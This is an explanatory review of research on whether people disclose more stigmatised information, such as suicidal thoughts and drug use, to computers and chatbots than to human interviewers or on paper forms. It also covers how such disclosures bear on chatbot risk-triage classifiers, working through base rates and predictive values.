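# Self-disclosure to machines and what it means for AI risk triage

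## Self-disclosure, risk triage and why the listener matters

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information about oneself. Since at least 1969, researchers have compared what people disclose to a computer with what they disclose to an interviewer or on a paper form, and on average people have told the computer somewhat more. The research deals mostly with stigmatised, illegal or distressing information, such as drug use, crimes and thoughts of suicide. It became more important in practice when people began telling general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT about such things, because the companies that run them have to decide which conversations suggest danger and how to respond.

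In an invented case, Ellen, aged 46, has thought about killing herself on several evenings this month. Her doctor asks whether she has had any such thoughts, and she says no because the doctor also treats her mother. A week later she finds the same question on a clinic form and ticks "several days". That night she types a full account to a chatbot, including how she would do it. Her state is the same throughout. Someone counting people at risk would miss her if they used the doctor's notes, record a mild case if they used the forms, and record a grave one if they used the chat logs. Other people would confide in a doctor they trust and type nothing to a chatbot.

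Real counts also depend on how and when people are asked. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* compared adolescents' ratings of their suicidal thoughts, given in response to prompts during daily life, with their later answers about the same period. Forty-eight adolescents reported suicidal thoughts when prompted. On the later survey, 20 of them denied having had any, which left a count of 28. In an interview, 17 of the 48 denied it, which left 31. Forgetting may explain part of the gap, and slightly more adolescents disclosed suicidal thoughts in the interview than on the survey, so the result doesn't fit a simple rule that people hide things from other people.

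Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues, in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours*, pooled 94 studies of people who had thought about, planned or attempted suicide, and estimated that 45.9% had told anyone. Their prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, ran from 12.3% to 81.8%. Part of that spread comes from how people reported, with lower rates when they did so verbally than when they wrote online. Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, found that 75.6% of 1,074 adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone, while *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* puts the figure at 52%.

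Disclosure propensity is the probability that a person with a given condition or intention tells a given listener about it. It depends on both the person and the listener. Ellen's, for example, is close to zero with her doctor and high with the chatbot. If 300 people in a town have suicidal thoughts, a propensity of 0.4 yields 120 disclosures and a propensity of 0.6 yields 180, though the number of suicidal people is the same. Social desirability bias, the tendency to answer in ways that make one look good to the listener, lowers propensity, and so do practical fears. In a survey reported in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), one participant worried that a hospital admission would leave nobody to watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease.

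### From a disclosure to a response

Risk triage means sorting conversations by apparent danger to decide which need a changed reply, human review or outside help. It usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores a conversation for indicators. An indicator is something that a risk taxonomy counts as a sign of danger, such as a stated plan, but it does not show that harm will follow. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system changes the chatbot's reply (for instance, by adding a crisis line's number), passes the conversation to a human reviewer, or both. The reviewer may then contact the user, a relative or the emergency services. A referral is a company's decision to pass information about a user to police or another outside body.

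Users disagree about whether an AI should immediately connect someone who discloses suicidal thoughts to a human. Varadarajan's team asked 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support to rank six replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. Of these participants, 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a human first and 24.8% ranked it last. Participants with several markers of risk had the weakest preference for crisis resources and human handoff over continued conversation.

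Four quantities describe how well the automated flag works. The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

Sona is a mental health chatbot whose alerts go to clinicians. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that alerts were set off in all 58 dialogues that independent raters classified as containing active suicidal thoughts (100% sensitivity) and in 2 of 309 comparison dialogues without such thoughts (99.4% specificity). The table combines these rates with a base rate of 0.15%, which is OpenAI's estimate, cited by Varadarajan and colleagues, of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who have conversations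 with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The two services differ, and Sona's figures describe dialogues, not people, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic for 10,000 users.

| | Explicit indicators present | No explicit indicators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 9,925 | 9,925 |
| Total | 15 | 9,985 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 15 out of 75, or 20%. The detector misses nobody and errs on only 0.6% of non-cases, yet four in five flags concern someone who gave no explicit sign, because there are so many non-cases that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are true cases. The 20% figure is also uncertain, because with 309 comparison dialogues the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 97.7% to 99.8%. At the lower end, the detector would raise about 230 false alarms and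 its positive predictive value would be 6%. At the upper end, it would raise 20 and the value would be 43%.

A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more true cases. Choosing a threshold is easier when the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the conversations it scores at 0.2 are true cases.

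The table's 15 cases are people who wrote something explicit. On an evening when Ellen types nothing, she is counted among the 9,985. A detector that reads conversations cannot detect her, but its measured sensitivity is still 100% because the raters identified cases from what users had written.

### Reasons to expect more disclosure to a machine

People disclose when the benefits seem to outweigh the risks, and much of the risk depends on how they expect the listener to react. Cox (2025) makes this argument about conversational programs in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*. Theories that predict people will be more candid with machines disagree about which risk the machine removes.

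The most familiar explanation for why people confide in programs is that they fear judgement, and a program cannot think less of them. One young person in *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* found it "almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human", and a user of AI companions in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) filtered less with the program than with a therapist. For *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) surveyed 2,400 people. Among those who saw generative AI both as non-human and as close to their own way of thinking, the odds of deep disclosure were about 11 times those in the baseline group. The survey took place at one point in time, so people who disclosed deeply may have come to see the program that way afterwards.

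People also turn to AI to avoid burdening or worrying someone else, a motive that has less to do with shame. In the survey by Varadarajan's team, this was the most common reason, given by 62.4% of participants. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so some were sparing people who would have listened. Another reason, given by 21.3%, was fear of what might happen if they told a professional. Convenience makes these motives harder to isolate. The 53 people in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) who had used AI in a mental health crisis reported having friends, relatives and other human help, but they rated AI as more available, so someone who confides in a chatbot at three in the morning may be doing so only because nobody else is awake.

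A second group of explanations concerns the channel. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, argued that computers lack social context cues, such as a face or another person's presence, which remind people that they have an audience. *It's only a computer* (2014) applies this idea to virtual interviewers, which are computer-generated characters or voices that conduct interviews. It predicts that people who talk to one will fear self-disclosure less and try less to manage the impression they make.

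People may also be more candid with machines because they believe nobody is watching. Weisband and Kiesler describe an illusion of privacy, in which answers seem to "disappear" into the machine, and suggest that users new to computers may not grasp the risks. If they are right, the extra candour rests on a mistake and should shrink as people learn where their answers go.

Online disinhibition is a broader idea. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, observed that people online reveal more, and also attack more, than they do in person, and named six causes:

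- anonymity
- invisibility
- delay between messages
- a sense that the other person's words arise inside one's own head
- a sense that online life is a game apart from reality
- the weakening of authority

Suler was writing about people who communicate with other people, and only part of the list applies to chatbots. A chatbot answers without delay, and many users are less anonymous because their accounts are in their own names. Invisibility still applies fully, as does the feeling of talking to oneself, which is perhaps stronger than with any human correspondent.

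The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Sundar and Kim tested it in *Machine Heuristic* (2019) by having 160 participants book a flight through a chat agent labelled as human or machine and then say whether they would hand over their credit card details. Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* reports that participants who believed machines were superior favoured the machine agent, while the label made no difference to the others. The experiment measured stated willingness to give a card number, which is valuable but not shameful. It is therefore evidence that a belief about security matters, and has little bearing on whether Ellen would admit to suicidal thoughts.

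### Reasons to expect no difference, or less

Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that people apply the same social rules to computers as to each other. In their best-known evidence, which concerns politeness, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. If the same rules apply to embarrassing questions, social desirability bias persists when a machine asks them, and the gain in candour disappears.

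Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and did not find the original effect. In the original, with about 20 people, the mean rating was 5.6 when the computer being rated asked for the rating and 4.5 when another computer did. In the repetition, it was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar's explanation is that the effect holds only while a technology is new, though participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared data and been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than desktop computers, so the theory may still hold for the chatbots people now confide in, even if it fails for the desktop computers it was based on.

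People may disclose less to a chatbot if they distrust it. A wrong or careless response can do far more harm to someone describing hallucinations or a suicide plan than to someone booking a flight. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help for suicidal thoughts. Participants were less inclined to turn to chatbots than to friends and family or to professionals. This does not contradict the survey by Varadarajan's team, which included only people who had already chosen AI for support.

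Fear that disclosures will be stored works in the same direction. Participants in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) thought an AI partner had no wish to misuse what they told it, yet one hesitated to send it a photograph because of privacy concerns. When presenting the flight experiment, Sundar warned that the people who run a program can have motives even if the program has none. A chatbot that recalls earlier remarks also shows that they were stored, and Cox reports that exact recall raised privacy concerns. A person may also wonder whether privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain confidential communications out of court, covers anything typed to a chatbot.

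### Comparisons that would tell the theories apart

A doctor across a desk differs from a chatbot on a phone in several ways at once, since the doctor is human, visible and hard to reach, and keeps notes. Nearly every theory could therefore explain a difference in what people disclose to them. However, each theory makes a prediction that a narrower comparison can test.

| Theory | Prediction | Comparison that isolates it |
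|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgement | More to a program than to a person, on shameful topics only | One typed script, labelled as human or as machine |
| Absence of human presence | As much to a doctor who types as to a program; less once a face appears | The same doctor by text and in person; the same program with and without a face |
| Belief that nobody is watching | The gain vanishes if a person will read the answers | The same program with and without an announced reader |
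| Online disinhibition | More by text than in person, whoever replies, with more hostility as well | Text against speech, with anonymity varied |
| Machine heuristic | More to a program, card numbers included, but only among people who trust machines | Belief measured beforehand, then the label varied |
| Computers as social actors | Less to a program the more it talks like a person | The same program with personal and impersonal wording |
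| Distrust of machines | Less to a program as the stakes rise | The human or machine label varied for a trivial and a grave question |
| Fear of storage | Less to whichever listener keeps a record | The same listener with and without lasting records |

Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001), in *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, gave 3,047 web users the same questionnaire with a male researcher's picture, a female researcher's picture or only a logo, and in either personal or impersonal wording. Respondents could make up to seven embarrassing admissions, on matters such as cocaine use and not voting. They made an average of 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man and 3.31 with the woman. Neither the picture nor the wording made a significant difference. Reeves and Nass's theory predicts fewer admissions to the more human versions. The theory of human presence predicts the same if a still photograph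 is enough to create that presence, which is doubtful.

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the listener from that of the channel. The study asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others do not. The conversation was the same for everyone, but it took place with a doctor in person, a doctor by text or a chatbot. Mean willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in person, 4.23 with the doctor by text and 3.85 with the chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the doctor by text was not statistically significant, but both were clearly below the doctor in person. Taken at face value, this counts against the theory that a human presence inhibits people.

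The experiment is weaker evidence about machines as such. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they had chatted with a machine, people in the typing-doctor group averaged 5.12, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group, so many seem to have doubted that the doctor was real. Participants also only estimated what they would do, without disclosing anything.

The most useful experiment for risk triage would tell half the respondents that they were writing to a program and half that they were writing to a person, and would tell some in each group that a clinician would later read every word. If the respondents who expected a clinician still disclosed more to the program, the listener's immediate reaction was what had held people back. If the difference disappeared, people had been more open with the program because they expected no human to read their answers, and a company that announces human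 review would lose the candour its classifier relies on.

### Saying more, saying what is true, and predicting harm

Discussions of candour with machines often conflate three claims: that people tell a machine more than they would tell a person, that what they tell it is more truthful, and that these disclosures better predict harm.

Counting is enough to show that people say more to a computer. Across the 39 studies that Weisband and Kiesler pooled, people disclosed more to computers by an average of a third of a standard deviation.

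Confirming that a disclosure is true requires checking it against something outside the conversation, and researchers often skip this step. Tourangeau and colleagues, for example, equate more sensitive admissions with less social desirability distortion. That inference is reasonable when people have reason to conceal and none to exaggerate, but it fails if the form makes them careless. Early computer questionnaires often prevented respondents from correcting an answer, so some of the extra admissions may have been mistakes. Suler raises a more fundamental objection to the idea that the disinhibited self is the real one. In his view, someone who is shy in person and outgoing online is showing two sides of one personality, and neither is truer than the other.

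Researchers comparing self-reports with other evidence have found errors in both directions. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* describes a Danish study of 243 patients admitted after a suicide attempt. A year later, patients had not reported seven attempts that appeared in hospital records, while nine patients reported an attempt that the records did not list. In an Austrian community sample, further questioning showed that 15 of the 60 people who reported a suicide attempt had not intended to die or had stopped before acting. A listener that draws out more reports may also draw out more mistaken reports like these. According to *The prevalence of suicidal ideation identified by the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale*, new mothers may report more suicidal thoughts on a form than to a clinician, but it is uncertain which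 count is more accurate.

A true statement can still be a poor predictor of harm. The same article cites a clinic where between 16.7% and 27.8% of referred pregnant women reported suicidal thoughts and only one attempted suicide. The evidence in favour of machines is old and limited. *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* summarises a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which a computer interview appeared to predict suicidality better than the clinician's own interview.

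What disclosures to chatbots mean for triage depends largely on who has been keeping silent. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that people who told nobody had fewer social contacts than those who told someone, but also less frequent suicidal thoughts and less severe distress. If chatbots lead such people to disclose, the average disclosure will indicate less danger than it did before. Hallford and colleagues' findings point the other way, because disclosure was rarer among people who later died by suicide than in community samples. Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone* reports that close to 60% of people who died by suicide had no documented disclosure. A conversation with a chatbot that nobody else read would not count as documented.

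## Experiments comparing computer forms with paper and human interviewers

### A computer interview for suicidal patients

In 1973, the psychiatrist John Greist and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer program that interviewed 22 suicidal patients. The program summarised each patient's clinical state and used a mathematical model to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide. They liked answering the program better than answering a doctor. Another study, which looked back at past cases, found that its predictions of suicide attempts were more accurate than those of clinicians.

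In a comparison published in 1974, the program was more accurate than experienced clinicians about people who attempted suicide (sensitivity) and slightly less accurate about people who did not (specificity). The numbers were small. Time's *A computer may know* describes a comparison of 72 cases in which the computer correctly identified three patients. In a much larger study, *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), researchers rated 4,800 consecutive psychiatric admissions to a Veterans Administration hospital on most of the measures then thought to predict suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and attempts, but none of the methods the researchers tried could identify the individual patients involved.

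Greist's results are also weak evidence about candour. Patients who prefer a program do not necessarily tell it more, and the program may have predicted better because its model combined the answers more consistently than a clinician would. In *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts studied 102 patients in hospital after harming themselves, who answered a computer questionnaire on depression and suicidal thoughts and then saw a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better, perhaps partly because the patients' personalities influenced the psychiatrist's view of how ill they were. A program forms no impression of a patient's personality, so it could outperform a psychiatrist even if patients disclosed the same things to both. Greist's later work on a computer-run suicide interview, *Predictive value of baseline electronic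 Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, recommends combining systematic questioning with follow-up by a clinician.

### What removing the interviewer does

Other researchers measured disclosure directly, by asking the same questions in different formats and comparing the answers. Weisband and Kiesler's meta-analysis pooled the results of 39 such experiments from 1969 to 1994, with 100 measures in total. On average, people disclosed 0.62 standard deviations more to a computer than in a face-to-face interview, but only 0.20 more than on paper. If scores follow a bell curve, the average computer respondent disclosed more than did 73% of the people who faced an interviewer and 58% of those who filled in a paper form.

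Switching from an interview to a computer form both removes the interviewer and introduces a machine. Experiments that change only one of these suggest that removing the interviewer affects disclosure more. Hay (1990), as described by Lessler, randomly assigned about 1,500 schoolchildren to a paper questionnaire or a personal interview. On paper, 74% said they had drunk alcohol, compared with 63% in the interview. For cigarettes, the figures were 38% and 30%. In another experiment without computers, involving 3,200 people, the gap between paper and interview was larger for more sensitive behaviours.

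An experiment by Tourangeau varied five features of a survey, including who administered the questions and whether answers were recorded on paper or on a computer. Respondents who answered without an interviewer reported more sexual partners and more sexually transmitted diseases, which was the most consistent effect of the five. Using a computer instead of paper made a difference only occasionally, depending on where the interview took place. An earlier review by Tourangeau and Yan, cited in Gnambs and Kaspar's *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (2014), gives rough estimates of both effects. Removing the interviewer multiplied reports of illicit drug use by a median of 1.3, while moving from paper to computer multiplied reports of sensitive behaviors by about 1.08.

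Weisband and Kiesler also looked for features of a study that made the effect larger or smaller. Using a computer increased disclosure by 0.35 standard deviations for sensitive questions and 0.16 for others. The increase was larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students (0.29) or other adults (0.16). Patients may have more to fear from the people who read their answers, though Weisband and Kiesler note that the patients may also have known less about computers. People seemed to disclose slightly more when they were alone at the computer, but that difference could have been due to chance.

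Weisband and Kiesler's average depends heavily on a few studies, falling from 0.33 to 0.21 when they removed six outliers. The effect also shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published between 1969 and 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and lower still from 1992 to 1994, though with a dip in the mid-1980s. The decline fits their suggestion that new users did not grasp the risks, but the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better than other adults. Another possibility is that computer forms had come to look more like paper ones and so felt more like a test.

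### Why two meta-analyses of computers and paper differ

In 1999, Richman and colleagues pooled 673 effect sizes from 61 studies and found almost no overall difference between computer and paper questionnaires. Gnambs and Kaspar later pooled 460 effect sizes from 48 samples, with 125,672 participants, and found that people reported sensitive behaviour 1.19 times as often on a computer (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 1.3).

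Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the studies measured. Richman's team concentrated on personality and social desirability scales, where a person who wants to look good can shift an answer by a point or two. Gnambs and Kaspar counted admissions of specific behaviours, such as using cocaine or carrying a weapon. Such admissions can have consequences, so respondents have more reason to care who might see them.

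Gnambs and Kaspar also included web surveys and surveys with recorded audio, which Richman's team had left out. They accepted only anonymous surveys because earlier research suggested that computers increase disclosure only when respondents are anonymous. Neither result contradicts Weisband and Kiesler's much larger figure for face-to-face interviews, because both results compare computers with paper forms, which already involve no interviewer.

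The two results are also closer than they look. If 50 people in 1,000 admit to something on paper, a ratio of 1.19 means that nine or ten more would admit to it on a computer. Gnambs and Kaspar call their figure an odds ratio, but they calculated it by dividing one percentage by the other, so it is a ratio of proportions. The distinction hardly matters for rare behaviours, but it matters more for common ones. If 300 people in 1,000 report a behaviour on paper, a ratio of proportions of 1.19 implies 357 reports on a computer, while an odds ratio of 1.19 implies 338.

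Gnambs and Kaspar measured how sensitive each behaviour was by using a large survey of American teenagers and dividing the number who skipped the question by the number who answered yes. Heroin use scored high and fighting scored low. For American samples in 2008, their model predicted a ratio of 1.63 for behaviours near the top of this scale and 1.43 for those near the bottom. Both predictions are above the overall average because 2008 was near the end of a rising trend. The predicted ratio had fallen from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, then recovered to 1.19 in 2005. They suggest that the novelty of computers wore off and that web surveys then brought a new rise.

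Whether other respondents were nearby made more difference than how sensitive the questions were. The predicted ratio was 1.61 when people answered alone and 1.18 when others were nearby. Answering on a screen can even be less private than answering on paper. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes an experiment with 368 students in Minnesota, who reported most of the behaviours more often on paper. Those who sat very close together at the computers reported the least.

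For risk triage, the breakdown by subject is less encouraging than the average. The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behaviour, 1.17 for substance use, 1.14 for delinquency (which included carrying weapons and assault), and 1.07 for a category that combined suicide attempts with physical and sexual abuse. Neither of the last two differed significantly from no effect. Suicide plans and attempts ranked fourth lowest of 15 behaviours on the sensitivity scale, so teenagers may already have been fairly willing to report them anonymously on paper, which would have left less room for a computer to increase reporting.

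### An experiment with 1,690 teenage boys

In an experiment published in *Science* in 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents in a national survey of American males aged 15 to 19 to one of two formats. About 80% heard the questions through headphones and answered by pressing keys on a computer. The rest answered the same questions on paper. Both groups answered at home or somewhere nearby, such as a restaurant, without speaking to an interviewer.

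The table shows how many boys per 1,000 reported each behaviour, based on percentages in Portner's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998) and New Scientist's *Sex And Drugs And Teenage Boys* (1998). Figures marked "about" come from rounded numbers.

| Behaviour | Paper | Computer | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with another male | 15 | 55 | 40 | 3.8 |
| Crack cocaine in the past year | 33 | 60 | 27 | 1.9 |
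| Carried a gun in the past month | 80 | 120 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Injected street drugs | about 12 | about 50 | about 38 | about 4 |
| Sex with someone who injects drugs | about 2 | about 30 | about 28 | about 17 |
| Drank alcohol | about 650 | about 650 | about 0 | about 1 |

The odds of a report are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. For sex with another male, they were 55/945, or 0.058, on the computer and 15/985, or 0.015, on paper. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.8. To convert an odds ratio back into cases, one needs the rate on paper:

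- Multiply the paper odds by the ratio: 0.0152 × 3.8 = 0.058.
- Divide the result by one plus itself: 0.058 / 1.058 = 0.055, or 55 in 1,000.
- Subtract the 15 who reported it on paper, which leaves 40 additional reports.

The odds ratio for carrying a gun was only 1.6, but the computer again produced 40 more reports per 1,000 because far more boys already reported it on paper. A service therefore needs both the starting rate and the odds ratio to estimate how many more disclosures to expect.

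Some of these differences are imprecise because only about 340 boys used paper. A rate of 1.5% in that group is about five boys. A rough calculation that ignores the survey's weighting gives a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 58 additional reports per 1,000 boys of sex with another male. The seventeenfold difference for sex with someone who injects drugs may depend on a single boy in the paper group.

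The headphones complicate the comparison because they helped boys who had trouble reading. Laura Lindberg, one of the researchers, suggested to Portner that respondents may think other people are less likely to read answers stored in a computer. The experiment could not separate the effect of this greater sense of privacy from that of better comprehension. Gnambs and Kaspar found no additional gain from audio across their studies, which supports the privacy explanation, but they thought their samples might include too few people with poor literacy to rule out the other.

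### Whether the extra reports are true

Random mistakes could produce a pattern much like the one in the table. Suppose the boys at the computer gave the wrong answer to 4% of questions, beyond any mistakes they would have made on paper. Very few boys have injected drugs or had sex with another male, so nearly all the mistakes on those questions would be false admissions. Reports of sex with another male would rise from 15 to 54 per 1,000, crack use from 33 to 70 and gun carrying from 80 to 114. Reports of alcohol use would barely change, from 650 to 638, because false denials would roughly cancel out false admissions.

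These numbers are close to the real ones. An additional error rate of 4% is high for simple questions, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the rates alone cannot rule it out, because the most stigmatised behaviours were also the rarest. Asking about something rare but harmless would help distinguish carelessness from honesty, since mistakes would raise the reported rate and greater honesty would not.

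*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* describes a study of 139 women and 259 men near Mombasa, Kenya, many of them sex workers, who each answered the same questions both on an audio computer and in a face-to-face interview. On the computer, 8.9% of the men reported rape, compared with 3.9% in person, and 10.8% reported injecting drugs, compared with 2.3%. But 49.3% of the women reported on the computer that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% in person. Many of them probably misunderstood the question and meant that someone had paid them, a mistake an interviewer could have noticed.

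Participants in the same study reported sex work, anal sex and sex between males less often on the computer than to an interviewer. The researchers had recruited them into an HIV trial because of these behaviours. Some may have overstated them to an interviewer to qualify, in which case the lower count was more accurate. An interviewer's presence can lead people to conceal behaviour, but also to exaggerate it when they have something to gain.

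*Does Computer Survey Technology Improve Reports on Alcohol and Illicit Drug Use* compared two separate French surveys, one by audio computer and one by telephone, and also found differences in both directions. Adults aged 18 to 29 had 1.45 times the odds of reporting illicit drug use on the computer as on the telephone. Among men aged 30 to 44, the odds of reporting drugs other than cannabis were 0.61 times as high on the computer. Differences between the samples may account for some of this.

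Under-reporting is common, so greater honesty is a reasonable first guess when reports increase. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which survey estimates of smoking were up to nine percentage points lower than those from biological tests. Turner and colleagues mention an estimate that face-to-face interviews captured only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States.

A few researchers have checked whether a computer brings answers closer to the truth. Gnambs and Kaspar describe three such studies:

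- Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) compared students' answers about bad grades with university records. Students hid less in a web survey than on the telephone.
- Hewett and colleagues (2008) tested people for sexually transmitted infections. Reports of risky sexual behaviour predicted infection better when people gave them to an audio computer than to an interviewer.
- Van Griensven and colleagues (2006) compared reports of drug use with biological tests. Reports on a computer were more accurate than those on paper, although this was a descriptive comparison.

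All three results favour the computer, but only van Griensven's team compared it with paper. The other two show that people answer more accurately without an interviewer, and a paper form might have worked just as well.

There is also evidence against the assumption that more admissions mean more accurate answers. Gnambs and Kaspar cite Lelkes and colleagues (2012), who found that anonymous respondents reported more undesirable behaviour but did so less accurately. One explanation is that people take less care when nobody can hold them to their answers. Anonymity may therefore both reduce deliberate concealment and increase careless error, and either effect would raise the number of admissions.

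The studies that checked whether answers were true dealt with grades, infections and drugs, which all leave a record or a biological trace, but suicidal thoughts leave neither. Researchers can check a reported suicide attempt against hospital files, and they can follow people who disclose suicidal thoughts to see what happens to them, as Greist's team tried to do. Neither method shows whether someone who reported suicidal thoughts had them.

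### From forms to chatbots

Experiments with forms can show that the format itself changes people's answers, because researchers can assign formats at random and ask everyone the same question. Researchers can rarely do this in studies of chatbot users, since people choose whether to use a chatbot and what to tell it. The form experiments therefore give good reason to expect that people will admit to more when alone with a screen than when facing an interviewer, particularly about highly stigmatised behaviour.

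It is less certain how far this applies to chatbots, because a chatbot, like an interviewer, replies, asks follow-up questions and may express sympathy or concern. A form does none of this, and most of the gain from computer forms came from removing the interviewer. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished experiment in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer did, but a picture does not respond to what someone has just admitted. Experiments with virtual interviewers are a closer comparison because virtual interviewers do respond.

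Forms also ask directly about subjects that a chatbot user has to raise herself. When a clinic form asks a patient whether she has had suicidal thoughts, she has to answer yes, answer no or leave a visible blank. A researcher can calculate what percentage of people answered yes on a form, but a company cannot calculate the equivalent figure from conversations in which nobody asked.

These surveys also differ from chatbot conversations in who takes part and what they risk by disclosing. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded psychiatric patients with severe mental illness, and the median age across their samples was 19. They also excluded surveys that linked sensitive answers to identifiable people, whereas many chatbot users have accounts in their own names. An admission of carrying a gun is only counted in the results of an anonymous survey, but a company may review the conversation if a user tells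 its chatbot the same thing.

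## Experiments with virtual interviewers and chatbots

The gain in candour from computer forms probably extends to chatbots if people speak more freely to a virtual interviewer, which responds to what they say, than to a person. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments used different human comparisons and measured different things. Some researchers counted admissions, some counted words, and some only asked people how comfortable they felt.

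### The belief experiment of 2014

*It's only a computer*, by Jonathan Gratch, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California, examined whether believing that someone is listening makes people hold back even when nobody else is in the room. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each participant spoke aloud with the same animated character on a screen, part of a system called SimSensei.

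The interview began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from. It then turned to symptoms, with questions such as how easily they slept, and ended on pleasant subjects, such as what they were most proud of. The character nodded, asked for more detail and said it was sorry when the participant shared bad news.

Before the interview, the researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character and chose its replies. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled the character like a puppet, could see and hear them, and would pick its lines from a recorded set. They told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity. The researchers also varied whether the AI or a person actually chose the lines, which gave four combinations.

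| | Software chose the lines | A hidden operator chose the lines |
|---|---|---|
| Participant heard "computer" | True | False |
| Participant heard "human" | False | True |

This design separates two explanations that usually go together. If participants' belief affects how much they disclose, the top and bottom rows should differ. If people open up because a human operator makes the conversation run better, the left and right columns should differ. The operators were not supposed to know what each participant believed, so the researchers discarded 21 sessions in which an operator found out.

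After the interview, participants filled in questionnaires. One measured how afraid they had been that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Another measured impression management, the effort to appear better than one is, by their agreement with implausibly flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions". A third measured how easy they found the system to use.

| Mean score | Heard "computer" | Heard "human" | Operator in control | Software in control |
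|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.5 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Usability | 72.5 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 67.2 |

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear (p = 0.03) and less impression management (p = 0.05). Whether software or a human operator actually controlled the character had no significant effect on either measure. It affected only usability, probably because the software made more mistakes than the operators, and those mistakes did not make people more afraid.

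The effects are modest. The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39. At 0.39, the average person in the computer group was less afraid than about 65% of the human group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in fear runs from 0.2 to 3.9 points, and the interval for impression management starts almost exactly at zero.

None of these scores measures what anyone disclosed. The impression management scale measures how people presented themselves on a questionnaire afterwards, which may not match how they answered the interviewer. A longer journal article on the experiment, which Lucas led, added observed behaviour. Alsaad and colleagues summarise this line of research as finding that people who believed they faced a computer also displayed their emotions more intensely, and that raters judged them more willing to disclose.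 Such ratings are better evidence than a participant's own account, but they are still judgements of openness, not counts of the symptoms or secrets a person revealed.

### Who left the analysis, and who was never in it

At the end, participants had to say whether a computer or a human had controlled the character. The researchers excluded everyone whose answer contradicted what they had been told at the start. Together with the 21 compromised sessions, this cut the sample from 239 to 154, with 77 people who believed a computer was in control and 77 who believed a human was. The paper doesn't report how many people failed the belief check, but subtraction gives 64, or 29% of the 218 who remained after the compromised sessions were removed. The software broke down in nine more sessions, so most of the tests used data from 145 people. The test of fear used data from 134, because eleven participants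 did not complete that questionnaire.

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but dropping people because of what they say afterwards can undo this. Suppose that belief has no effect on fear, and that each group has 30 wary people with a fear score of 24 and 70 relaxed people with a score of 16, so both groups average 18.4. Suppose also that 15 wary people in the computer group fail the check because they suspect someone is secretly watching, and 15 relaxed people in the human group fail because they doubt anyone is there. Once they are dropped, the computer group averages 17.4 and the human group 18.8, a difference of 1.4 points even though belief had no effect. The difference in the actual experiment was 2.1 points.

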